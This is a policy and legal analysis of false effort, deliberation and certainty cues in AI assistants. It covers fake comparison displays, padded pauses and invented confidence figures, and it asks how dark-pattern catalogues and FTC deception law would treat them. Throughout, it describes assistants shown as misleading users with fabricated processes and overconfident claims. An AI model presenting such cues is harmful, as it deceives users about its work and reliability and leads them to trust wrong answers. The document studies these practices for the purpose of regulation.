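Wording has produced larger effects than pauses or reasoning displays, but the main experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are now outdated. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They did so 96% of the time for "I am certain it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments for each phrase, but a 92-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. A plain "I would answer it's" scored 68%, the same as "I'm fairly sure it's", so people may treat an answer with no stated doubt as a fairly confident one.

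Longer answers can also seem more certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its explanation alone. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o on questions chosen so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

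Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is useful to regulators because it shows that honest wording is possible and that users respond to it. However, the result concerns only what people believe, and they may still act on an answer they doubt.

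Longer explanations raised confidence in this study, but longer reasoning made no difference to agreement in the hiring experiment. The two results are compatible because the first study measured reported confidence and the second measured decisions. The short reasoning in the hiring task may also have been long enough to persuade.

Expressions of doubt can change whether people accept an answer. In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in it and less inclined to agree with its answers. They relied less on wrong answers and were right more often. The experiment tested added doubt rather than false certainty, but it implies that when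 an assistant sounds sure without good reason, some people will accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned.

### Do users notice?

If users could spot false cues, they could discount them and regulators would have less to do. Most of the 34 people Shi and colleagues interviewed spotted blatant tricks. 29 saw through a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor, and 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations. But only 19 flagged an answer padded with needless explanation. Padding is therefore a good way to raise users' confidence, since length impresses people and many do not see it as a trick.

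The overall recognition rate is uncertain. The paper reports it as 82.9% of all cases, but also reports that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would be 68%. Interviewers explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after the explanation. Even 68% is probably too high for everyday use, because the interviewers asked participants directly whether anything felt manipulative. The participants were also all between 18 and 29, and many studied or worked in computing or design. None of the scenarios included a fake progress message or an added pause. In the delay experiment, nearly one in five people who waited 20 seconds for every answer did not report noticing any delay.

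Participants who recognised a manipulative reply still preferred it in 18.4% of cases, often because they found it comforting or convenient. One participant knew that a flattering estimate of their IQ was unrealistic but still wanted it.

Participants blamed different parties depending on what had gone wrong. For the fake counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When an assistant supplied academic references that it had probably made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People seem more likely to see invented evidence as a malfunction than as a business practice. If so, a regulator that waits for complaints about companies may hear little about false cues of reasoning or certainty. Disclaimers made responsibility even less clear, and one participant said that they put the company in a "grey area".

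### Purchases and continued use

Of these cues' possible effects, researchers have measured the effect on spending the least. The closest evidence comes from Buell and Norton, who recorded people's stated choices and intentions about mock travel sites. None of the chatbot experiments described here offered participants a paid plan or checked whether they came back a month later.

Ordinary dark patterns provide a better benchmark. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how they affect sign-ups for a dubious service. According to the summary by Shi and colleagues, subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood of signing up compared with a neutral design. The subtle patterns often went unnoticed, and less educated people were more susceptible to them. Aggressive patterns provoked a backlash.

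False cues may not be as powerful as conventional dark patterns. Conventional dark patterns often act on the choice itself, for example by making it hard to say no, so they can work on someone who believes nothing false. A false cue has to change a belief, and that belief then has to affect the purchase. Comparing the doubling with the four-point rise in the hiring experiment doesn't show that cues are weak, because agreement in that experiment started at 77.3% and could not have doubled.

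Ratings cannot replace evidence about behavior, because they do not reliably predict what people do. Delay made answers seem more thoughtful without changing how people used the chatbot. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated full reasoning texts the least helpful, yet these texts increased acceptance of correct answers the most. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, but making the AI warmer or more personal had no significant effect on that reliance. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. This is a correlation, but it suggests that cues of effort, deliberation and certainty deserve more attention than friendliness, since all three can make a system seem competent.

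A company could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. It could show a "Comparing policies" display to a random half of its users, give the other half the same answers without it, and compare how many in each group bought a policy or renewed their subscription. Companies routinely test interface changes this way, so some may already have the results. An academic team would struggle to do the same without access to a commercial assistant and its billing records, which a regulator could demand.

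## Where do catalogues of dark patterns place these cues?

Regulators and researchers keep catalogues of dark patterns, which name and define each trick. Shared names let researchers count how often a trick occurs and help officials in different countries recognise that they are dealing with the same one. Most catalogues have no entry for false cues that a regulator could cite, although several list similar tricks.

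### How the main catalogues sort patterns

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, ran a program through about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites. They found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types and described each type by five attributes:

- asymmetric: the design puts unequal burdens on the available choices;
- covert: it hides its effect on the user;
- deceptive: it creates false beliefs through misstatements, misleading statements or omissions;
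- hides information: it obscures or delays something the user needs to know;
- restrictive: it limits the choices available.

Only one of these attributes requires a false belief. The study counts a countdown timer as a dark pattern even if the sale does end on time, because the timer can hurry people without their realising it. To find the false timers, the researchers revisited the sites every four hours for five days. For 157 of the 393 timers, the offer was still available after the deadline.

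Some of the other false messages resemble false effort cues. Twenty sites showed invented activity messages, and most generated them at random, for example by picking a random number of people "currently viewing" a product. Mathur and colleagues also describe a "lucky draw" among possible discounts whose result the site had fixed in advance. This may be the cue most similar to the fake insurance comparison, because both display a process that never took place. The researchers classified it as "visual interference", which covers steering people through style and presentation.

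The true number of false activity messages may be higher, because the researchers ignored any message that came from a company's server. They could not see how the server had produced it. Outsiders often cannot see how assistants' progress messages are produced either.

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts patterns by how specific they are. It merges 262 entries from earlier catalogues into 64 types on three levels. The top level has five general strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The middle level has 24 patterns, each of which defeats a particular user expectation. The bottom level has 35 specific ways of doing this on a screen. For instance, a fake countdown timer is a low-level pattern under "urgency", which falls under "social engineering", the use of people's biases to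 make a particular action more likely.

Gray and colleagues also reproduce the regulators' own lists, which reflect what each body has the power to do:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a 2022 list with seven headings. Most of its entries concern shopping, such as hidden costs and messages about low stock.
- The appendix to the FTC's 2022 staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, has eight headings. Many of its entries have falsity built into their names, such as "false activity messages" and "baseless countdown timer", which suits an agency that enforces a ban on deception.
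- The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, finished its guidelines on social media in 2023. It invented its own six headings: overloading, skipping, stirring, obstructing, fickle and left in the dark. They concern designs that affect people's control over their personal data.

Catalogues of dark patterns keep growing. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) collected 68 types from 113 publications, including 24 missing from an earlier taxonomy by Gray. So a cue's absence from a catalogue may mean only that nobody has proposed adding it yet.

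### The catalogue for chatbots

The most relevant catalogue is the May 2026 report by Joshi and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). They started with patterns that earlier research had named, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and worked out how each might appear in a conversation. They then looked for examples in existing products, news reports and their own test chats. The result is 37 patterns in five groups:

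- data and memory exploitation (9 patterns), such as implying that a chat is private when company staff can read it;
- informationally misleading design (8), such as letting a chatbot pose as a real person;
- user autonomy compromised for engagement (4), such as rewarding people for logging in every day;
- false social and emotional connection (7), such as making users feel guilty for leaving;
- incentivised and coercive monetisation (9), such as sending a blurred picture that only paying users can open.

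An entry shows that a pattern could occur in a chatbot, but not that it is common. For some patterns, such as making people pay to avoid losing something they already have, the researchers had found no chatbot that used them.

The entry that best fits false cues is "misrepresenting". It covers explicit false statements about a company's own service that lead the user to buy something, keep engaging or otherwise benefit the company. One example is chatbots that told users they never hallucinate (make things up). "Comparing 214 policies" fits because it is a false statement about what the service is doing. "97% sure" also fits because it overstates the service's reliability, as the claim never to hallucinate does.

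One entry, "Hallucinations", covers false or unsupported information that a chatbot presents with confidence. It overlaps with certainty cues but is mainly about wrong answers, so it would probably not cover the "97% sure" in variant 2 of the travel-insurance example, where the recommendation was right.

The cue "Weighing your needs" is harder to place. "Obviously faking capabilities" covers products that feign abilities they lack, with empathy as the main example. "Playacting" covers pretend behaviour, such as a companion chatbot discussing a film it claims to have watched. A false deliberation cue resembles both, but an insurance assistant may well be able to weigh a traveller's needs, even though it did not do so this time.

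The report also lists "fake social proof", which exaggerates how many other people use or like a product. Replika, a companion app, told users that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while smaller text said that 10 million people had joined. Like the figure of 214 policies, this claim makes the service look better than the facts support. Unlike an effort cue, though, it describes other customers rather than work done for the person reading it.

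Joshi and colleagues may have given false cues little attention because they concentrated on chatbots used for social and emotional purposes. Their recommendations include labelling paid content and telling users when a chatbot's emotions are simulated, but do not cover progress messages, reasoning displays or stated confidence. Other recent work has a similar emphasis, such as Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) on "relationship-based deceptive patterns". DarkBench also leaves out those three kinds of cue.

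### Placing the travel-insurance cues

The table below shows where each cue would fall in the catalogues if the company had faked it. The last column adds the hidden sponsorship for comparison. An "entry" is a specific pattern, and a "broad heading" is a general category or attribute, used when no specific pattern fits.

| Catalogue | "Comparing 214 policies" | "Weighing your needs" | "97% sure" | Hidden sponsorship |
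|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Broad heading: deceptive | Broad heading: deceptive | Broad heading: deceptive | Broad heading: hides information |
| Gray and colleagues | Broad heading: social engineering | Broad heading: social engineering | Broad heading: social engineering, loosely | Entry: disguised ad |
| OECD | None; activity messages are nearest | None | None | Entry: disguised ads |
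| EDPB | None | None | None | None |
| FTC appendix | None; false activity messages are nearest | None | None | Entry: disguised ads |
| Joshi and colleagues | Entry: misrepresenting | Partial: playacting or faking capabilities | Entry: misrepresenting | Entry: disguised ads |

Some of these placements are debatable. The fake comparison could go under Gray's "sneaking" instead, because the company concealed that it had compared nothing. But the catalogues clearly cover the sponsorship better than the cues. Four of the six have an entry for disguised advertising, and only the CDT report has one that fits any of the cues.

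Even that entry is very general. "Misrepresenting" could cover almost any lie a company tells about its product, so it adds little to an ordinary ban on deception. A designer who read it would not learn that a scripted "Comparing 214 policies" message was a problem.

None of the six catalogues has an entry for the 20-second wait. The EDPB's "longer than necessary" covers extra steps on the way to a privacy control, rather than a wait like this one. The EDPB's list would be relevant mainly if a cue affected what personal data people shared, for example if "Weighing your needs" encouraged a traveller to enter details of an illness.

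Among the patterns that appear in most of the catalogues, false scarcity and fake social proof are the most similar to these cues. Like a false effort cue, a false "only 3 left" message makes an offer more attractive through a factual claim that shoppers cannot easily check. Regulators who already object to one have a good reason to object to the other. However, the two probably affect people differently. A stock warning hurries shoppers into buying before they have compared offers, while a fake comparison can persuade them that someone has already done this for them.

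To add a missing pattern under the method Gray and colleagues describe, the proposer writes a definition in the standard form for its level, then decides whether it repeats an existing entry, extends one or is new. A middle-level entry for false cues might read: "Fabricated process subverts the user's expectation that a display of work describes work the system did, instead leading the user to place too much value on the result." Invented source counts, padded delays and scripted deliberation could be listed below it. A made-up confidence figure would need a separate entry, since it misstates how reliable the answer is rather than how the system produced it.

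These entries could be harder to detect than other low-level patterns, which Gray and colleagues expect to be detectable by software, manual inspection or other technical means. An investigator can identify a fake timer by waiting for it to run out, but may need the company's logs to identify a fake comparison.

### What a catalogue can do in law

The simplest legal use of a catalogue is as guidance. The FTC's appendix shows companies which designs worry its staff, but it does not change the statute. Lawyers have disagreed about how much such lists matter. *"Dark Patterns" Loom Large in New FTC Staff Report* (2022), a post on the advertising-law blog Ad Law Access, is less certain, because of the staff report, about the blog's conclusion earlier that year that the new term did not seem to bring a new legal standard.

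Catalogues can also help enforcers use each other's decisions. According to Gray and colleagues, few decisions name a specific dark pattern, and many describe the violation only in general terms. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that pre-selected consent, which corresponds to the "bad defaults" entry in their catalogue, violates EU data protection law. An official who knows the entry can find that ruling and others like it. False cues have no comparable label, so officials elsewhere could struggle to find a future decision about a fake progress bar.

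A published entry may also be evidence of what an industry knew. Once a well-known list describes invented source counts, a company that adds them to its assistant will find it harder to claim it saw no problem. Sales material can be stronger evidence. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied shopping sites with ready-made dark patterns, and two of them openly advertised practices that enable deceptive messages. A site that bought such a feature could hardly say the false messages were an accident. Buell and Norton's labor-illusion experiments already provide some evidence of what the industry could have known about false effort cues.

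A legislature or regulator can turn a catalogue into a blacklist, which makes the listed practices unlawful without proof that they affected anyone. India has a list of prohibited dark patterns, and *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) matches academic names such as "forced enrollment" to the practices on it. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also use a blacklist.

Copying a research catalogue into a blacklist would be a mistake, because researchers include designs that are harmful only in some circumstances. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude responded to a question about furniture by asking for the user's room dimensions and budget. They label this "privacy zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended, but they accept that such questions can be helpful. Their entry for hallucinations would cause even more trouble,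 because no company can yet prevent every confident error, and a ban that required no proof of effect could make almost any assistant unlawful. They say that some patterns should be avoided entirely, such as playing on users' emotions, targeting people when they are vulnerable, and sneaky purchases.

A blacklist entry for false cues would have to be much narrower. It could prohibit "stating that the system has compared products when it has not", since a company can control that conduct and a regulator can check it in the company's records. An entry for "appearing more certain than is justified" would be too broad, because it would cover ordinary calibration errors as well as deliberately false cues.

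A catalogue cannot establish the facts of a case. Even with a perfect entry for fake comparisons, an investigator would still have to show that this assistant did not compare the policies. Under a general ban on deception, a lawyer would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A company can still violate such a ban with a trick that no catalogue lists.

Catalogues and laws also differ in the harms they cover. Joshi and colleagues explain that legal definitions focus on practices that lead people to give up something of value, such as money or data, while design researchers also count psychological harm and harm that accumulates. Both cover the travel-insurance example because it involves a purchase. A design catalogue could include a false "Thinking" display on a free answer to a homework question, but a consumer-protection lawyer would first have to identify what the student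 gave up because of it.

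## Could the US ban on deceptive and unfair practices reach them?

Section 5 of the FTC Act does not list the practices it forbids, so a fake comparison can violate it even though most catalogues of dark patterns omit them. The FTC can argue that a practice is deceptive, unfair, or both, and needs to prove only one. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute, while the deception test comes from decades of cases, which the agency summarised in its 1983 policy statement. That statement does not bind judges, but a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992, according to a legal outline by Fair (2019).

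### The deception test

The first element is a representation, omission or practice. "Comparing 214 policies" is an express representation. A display can also imply things, which the FTC assesses by looking at the net impression, the overall message people take from the words, images and layout together. One court called this viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A 20-second wait or the phrase "Weighing your needs" may be too vague to mean much on its own, but next to a count of 214 policies, they suggest a thorough comparison made for this particular traveller.

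The second element is that the practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. When a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A company that displayed "Checking 200 sources" could not safely argue that a search had returned 200 results if many users thought the assistant had read them all. But the FTC does not consider it deceptive to sell American-made "Danish pastry" just because a few people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It would probably reach the same conclusion about "Thinking" if a few users took the word as proof that the assistant was conscious.

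The FTC also generally leaves puffery alone, but a company cannot excuse a serious claim by exaggerating it. One seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC rejected that argument because, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, the phrase made the antenna seem better than its rivals. An assistant that calls itself "the smartest shopper on Earth" is probably puffing, but the figure of 214 policies is different because it sounds like a plain count.

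The third element is materiality. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the company meant to imply it, or if it concerns a product's purpose, cost, safety or effectiveness. The company can try to rebut the presumption. If no presumption applies, the FTC can show materiality with a survey, testimony, or evidence that a product with the claimed feature costs more than one without it. Price evidence could matter for thinking levels, since OpenAI reserves the higher ones for more expensive plans.

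A company can violate the ban without intending to mislead anyone. In *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson explains how this can happen. Designers often run an A/B test, which shows two versions of a screen to different users, and keep the version that gets more sign-ups. If they never ask why it won, they may adopt a design that works by confusing people. A misleading "Thinking" display could arise the same way.

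### The unfairness test

The unfairness test requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. The injury is usually financial but can also involve health or safety. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss can count as substantial if it affects many people.

An old FTC rule on home insulation shows how a practice can be unfair even when nobody has lied. The FTC required sellers to test insulation by a set method and publish the result, called the R-value. It based the general duty to disclose on unfairness, because buyers had no standard measure for comparing products and so could not reasonably avoid a bad choice. The confidence that AI assistants state presents a similar problem, since users cannot tell whether one assistant's "97% sure" is as reliable as another's. But insulation buyers were spending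 money on the product they could not compare, and the FTC would have to show that badly calibrated answers cause a comparable loss.

### The sandpaper commercial

The most useful precedent for fake comparisons is a Supreme Court case about shaving cream. In television commercials for Colgate-Palmolive's Rapid Shave, an announcer said the cream was going straight onto "tough, dry sandpaper", and a razor then shaved the surface clean in one stroke. The surface was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after soaking it for about 80 minutes.

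By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that the commercials had exaggerated the cream's speed. The Court had to decide whether the fake demonstration would have been deceptive even if the cream had worked exactly as shown. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Chief Justice Warren (1965) identified three claims in the commercials: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed it, and that viewers were watching the experiment. The Court assumed that the first two were true but still ruled against Colgate, because the third was false and material.

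Colgate argued that buyers care about what a product does, not how an advertiser illustrates it. The Court answered by pointing to practices that were already illegal. A seller who invents a higher "original" price or a celebrity's endorsement deceives customers, even if the goods are worth what they pay or the product is excellent. In each case, the seller has told people that they can rely on something other than the seller's own word.

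The fake insurance comparison does the same thing, because it shows the traveller what looks like a check of the market as a reason to trust the recommendation. It is worse than the commercial in one respect, because the Court assumed that Colgate had carried out a real experiment elsewhere, whereas the assistant compared nothing.

The decision also helps separate decorative cues from false ones. The lower court had worried that the FTC's order would ban harmless props, such as mashed potato standing in for ice cream under hot studio lights. Warren replied that actors could eat the potato on screen, because the advertiser was not offering it as proof of anything. The potato would be a problem if the commercial invited viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture for themselves. A pulsing dot is like the harmless prop. TurboTax's animated tax form is closer to the potato used as proof, because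 Intuit wanted it to reassure customers that their returns were accurate.

AI companies might defend simulated work on the grounds that an animation is the only way to show real processing, which is invisible and often very fast. Colgate had a similar excuse, since real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television. The Court rejected it, reasoning that if television could not show the test honestly, it was the wrong medium for that kind of commercial. An assistant can avoid the problem more easily, by stating afterwards that it compared 214 policies in half a second.

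Suppose instead that it replayed this half-second comparison over 20 seconds. The work would be real, but the user would not be watching it happen. The Court assumed Colgate was in nearly the same position. The outcome would probably depend on materiality. Buell and Norton's experiments suggest that people value a service more when they watch the work, so the company could not assume that the replay was harmless.

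### Fake scans, false odds and invented messages

Later FTC cases apply the same principles to software. Office Depot, an American chain of office-supply shops, offered customers a free computer check using a program called PC Health Check. Customers first ticked boxes to show which of four common problems, such as frequent crashes, their computer had. According to the FTC, ticking any box produced a report of malware symptoms, regardless of what the scan found. The program then recommended repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

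Office Depot employees had complained since at least 2012, but the company told them to turn at least half of all computer checks into sales, according to an FTC blog post. Office Depot suspended the program in late 2016, after a television station reported that its shops were finding malware on brand-new computers. In 2019 it agreed to pay $25 million, and its software supplier, Support.com, agreed to pay $10 million. The FTC later sent 541,247 refunds averaging $63.35.

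The Office Depot case is the FTC's closest to a false effort cue, because customers saw a process that had no effect on the answer. It fits less well when an assistant's recommendation is good, because the FTC charged that the diagnosis itself was false. The FTC also accused Support.com of providing the means for Office Depot's deception. It could make the same accusation against a developer that sold other companies a ready-made "Comparing policies" animation that ran without any comparison taking place.

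Credit Karma, a free service for checking credit scores, is the best precedent for false certainty. From 2018 to 2021 it told users that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and sometimes that they had "90% odds" of getting one. According to the FTC (2022), lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied for many of these offers. If the 90% figure applied to the same offers, it was too high by roughly 20 percentage points. Errors of about this size can therefore be serious enough for a regulator to act on, and GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points in the question-answering test described earlier. The important difference is that Credit Karma wrote its claims itself, whereas a model generates an AI assistant's claims.

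Credit Karma also knew from its A/B tests that people clicked more often on "pre-approved" than on "excellent" odds. The FTC quoted an employee who wrote that if a customer had only a good chance, "then we should call it that". Disclaimers did not help much, because they were often small and some repeated the misleading 90% figure. The company agreed to pay $3 million, to stop misrepresenting people's odds of approval, and to keep records of its user testing. A similar record-keeping requirement would be valuable in a case about AI cues, because a company's own tests may be the best evidence of how a display affects people.

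The FTC has also acted against companies that passed off automated messages as human. NGL, an app for receiving anonymous messages from friends, had fewer than 1,000 downloads in its first six months. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), the company then wrote more than 1,000 fake messages, such as "I miss you", and sent them to users millions of times. Users could pay up to $9.99 a week to learn who wrote to them, but received only hints, such as the sender's type of phone. The company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million, and the FTC also sought to bar them from misrepresenting who had sent a message. A 2025 complaint against the maker of a similar app, Sendit, makes much the same allegations, according to the Justice Department.

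Like a false effort cue, NGL's fake messages misled people about where something came from. The case also includes unusually good evidence that the deception affected behaviour. One founder noticed that people in countries where English was not the main language were more likely to abandon the app, because messages in English were obviously fake. This suggests that people kept using NGL partly because they believed the messages were real, although it was not a controlled experiment.

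Office Depot, Credit Karma and NGL all settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. The Colgate decision carries far more legal weight than these three newer cases, even though their facts look more familiar. There is little case law on AI itself. As of March 2026, none of the 13 AI consumer cases on the FTC's website appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits, according to *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) by the think tank TechFreedom.

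### What a violation can cost

Amazon's settlement over its Prime subscription shows how expensive dark patterns can become. The FTC accused the company of using confusing screens to enrol people without their knowledge and of making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled on the fourth day of a jury trial that began on 22 September 2025, agreeing to a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025).

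A false "Thinking" message would probably not cost a company nearly that much. The FTC had charged Amazon under both Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a law on online subscriptions. Days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). The FTC described the settlement as only the third ROSCA case in which it had obtained a civil penalty. ROSCA covers disclosure, consent and cancellation, so a fake comparison would probably not violate it unless the company also hid a subscription's terms.

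Section 5 is weaker as a way to make companies pay. The FTC had long used Section 13(b) to win refunds in court for Section 5 violations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision does not allow them. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks Congress to restore this power. A company can still agree to pay, as Credit Karma did after the ruling. One that breaks a final FTC order faces a penalty for each violation, which in 2022 could reach $46,517. But a company that fakes a comparison for the first time may risk little more than an order to stop.

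### The three insurance recommendations

The deception case is strong in variant 1, where the cues were false and the policy was poor. The company's records would show that no comparison took place, and the FTC could ask for the calculation behind the 97%.

Even if a "sponsored" label revealed that an insurer had paid for the answer, a traveller could still reasonably believe that the assistant had compared 214 policies before choosing one to promote. The case therefore does not depend on the hidden sponsorship, although disclosing it might make some people trust the comparison less.

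An unfairness claim is also possible in variant 1. A traveller with bad cover could face a large medical bill, and a fake comparison has few benefits to offset that harm. The company would argue that the customer could have avoided the loss by reading the policy or checking another site. The FTC could reply that the display persuaded the customer that no further checking was necessary. This reply is reasonable, but the FTC would not need to risk the argument because deception would be easier to prove.

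Variant 2 has the same false display but a good policy. The Colgate decision is particularly useful here because it rejects the defence that the product was as good as promised. The FTC also accepts consumers' preferences as given, so it would not have to show that a real comparison would have led to a better policy. It would only have to show that people wanted a real comparison and were likely to act differently without one. An unfairness claim would have to rely on other customers who saw the same display and bought bad policies, as in variant 1.

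None of these precedents settles whether the company made the claim in variant 3, where the model added "97% sure" unprompted. By contrast, Credit Karma's staff chose the phrase "90% odds", and Office Depot's supplier configured the false scan.

The usual presumption of materiality also looks weaker here. The FTC supports it with the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business promotes what it believes customers care about. That makes sense for a slogan a marketing team approved, but not for a number that nobody at the company chose. The FTC might instead argue that the number concerns how well the product works, or produce a survey showing that people relied on it.

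Proving the claim misleading may be easier than it appears. Under a related doctrine, advertisers who make objective claims imply that they have grounds for them, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. The FTC could therefore ask what evidence the company had for its assistant's percentages, and might not need hundreds of insurance recommendations to show that "97%" was wrong. But a court might hesitate to apply a doctrine developed for advertising to every sentence an assistant generates.

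### Pauses and the word "thinking"

The FTC's case is much weaker against a cue that makes no clear factual claim. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska. Its lawyers had argued that buyers would assume local people had made them by hand, but offered no evidence that buyers believed this. An artificial pause is similar because it has no label and people may interpret it in several ways.

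The delay experiment by Tan and colleagues offers some evidence of deception, but not enough. About 43 of its 240 participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. That could count as a significant minority, although the FTC's statement gives no percentage. Materiality would be harder to prove, since the delays did not significantly change how people used the chatbot. A company could also say it added the pause to give people time to read or think.

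If designers had written in internal documents that a delay would make users think the assistant was working harder, the FTC would presume that this interpretation was reasonable and infer that it was material. Whether the same pause was deceptive might therefore vary between companies, depending on the evidence of its purpose.

Another difficulty with the word "Thinking" is that it is often true in the sense the company means. The FTC would have to show that users took it to mean something more, and that this further meaning was false. The FTC would have a better case if the assistant displayed invented reasoning about a user's needs. Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment is some evidence that such text can affect decisions.

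### When the answer is free

A practice can be deceptive even if no purchase is involved, because information can be material when it affects other conduct. The FTC gives the example of a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters, which affected what owners did with cars they already had. Similarly, false cues often reach people who have already subscribed to an assistant or started using a free one.

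Credit Karma's service was also free to users, but the FTC counted the time they wasted on applications and the damage to their credit scores from lenders' checks as harm. NGL's basic app was free too, though the company made money by selling its users subscriptions. A regulator could look for similar consequences of a false cue in a free assistant, such as users upgrading to a paid plan or spending hours acting on a bad answer.

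A student who sees a fake "Checking 50 sources" message above a correct homework answer has paid nothing and may have lost nothing. The FTC could still argue that the message affected whether the student trusted the answer or came back the next day. The agency could presume that the message was material because its claim is express, but the company could try to rebut this with data showing that the message did not affect use. An unfairness claim would probably fail for lack of substantial injury.

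The harm an answer could cause matters more than its price. If the same fake message appeared above free advice to stop taking a medicine, it could seriously harm someone who believed it. The FTC treats health claims as material, and a danger to health can be a substantial injury under the unfairness test even when the user paid nothing.

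## What have US regulators and states done about AI assistants?

US regulators have acted against many sellers of AI products, usually over claims in their advertising. State legislatures have passed laws on chatbots, mainly to protect children and to stop software from passing as a person. Most of these measures would not apply to a false progress message or an invented confidence figure. The exceptions are general laws against deception and, possibly, a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026.

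### Cases about advertising

DoNotPay sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. It agreed to pay $193,000 under an order from January 2025. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI over claims about how much money buyers could make with its conversational AI product. A case against Growth Cave, a seller of online business programmes, also involved promised earnings. In all three cases, the alleged falsehoods were in sales pitches rather than in what the software told its users.

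The Workado case is closer to one about certainty cues. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. An August 2025 order bars the company from making such claims without evidence. If a company advertised that its assistant's confidence figures were 98% reliable, the FTC could bring almost the same case. An unprompted "97% sure" in the middle of a conversation, as in variant 3, would be harder to challenge.

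The Texas attorney general reached a settlement over a similar claim in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in its marketing. The same remedy would work well for confidence figures inside a conversation, because it would force the company in the travel-insurance example to admit that it had not calculated its "97% sure" figure.

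The FTC has also investigated chatbots over a different concern, their effects on children and teenagers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It issued the orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how their systems generate replies, so the answers may include some information about cues. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

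### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns what a company designs its system to pursue, whereas earlier FTC work on AI mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). The proposal followed an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments on it.

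The argument has four steps:

1. People use AI systems to get accurate predictions, recommendations or decisions that serve their own aims.
2. AI companies have claimed, openly or by implication, that their systems try to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
3. Users therefore reasonably expect that no undisclosed aim is distorting the output.
4. A company that steers outputs towards such an aim is probably deceiving its users, whatever its motive.

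The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A developer might also do this because of public pressure, its staff's politics, or to comply with state law.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's analysis, explains that hallucinations alone would not violate Section 5 under the proposal, because the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices. The FTC also accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that users often expect this. A footnote exempts both limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect.

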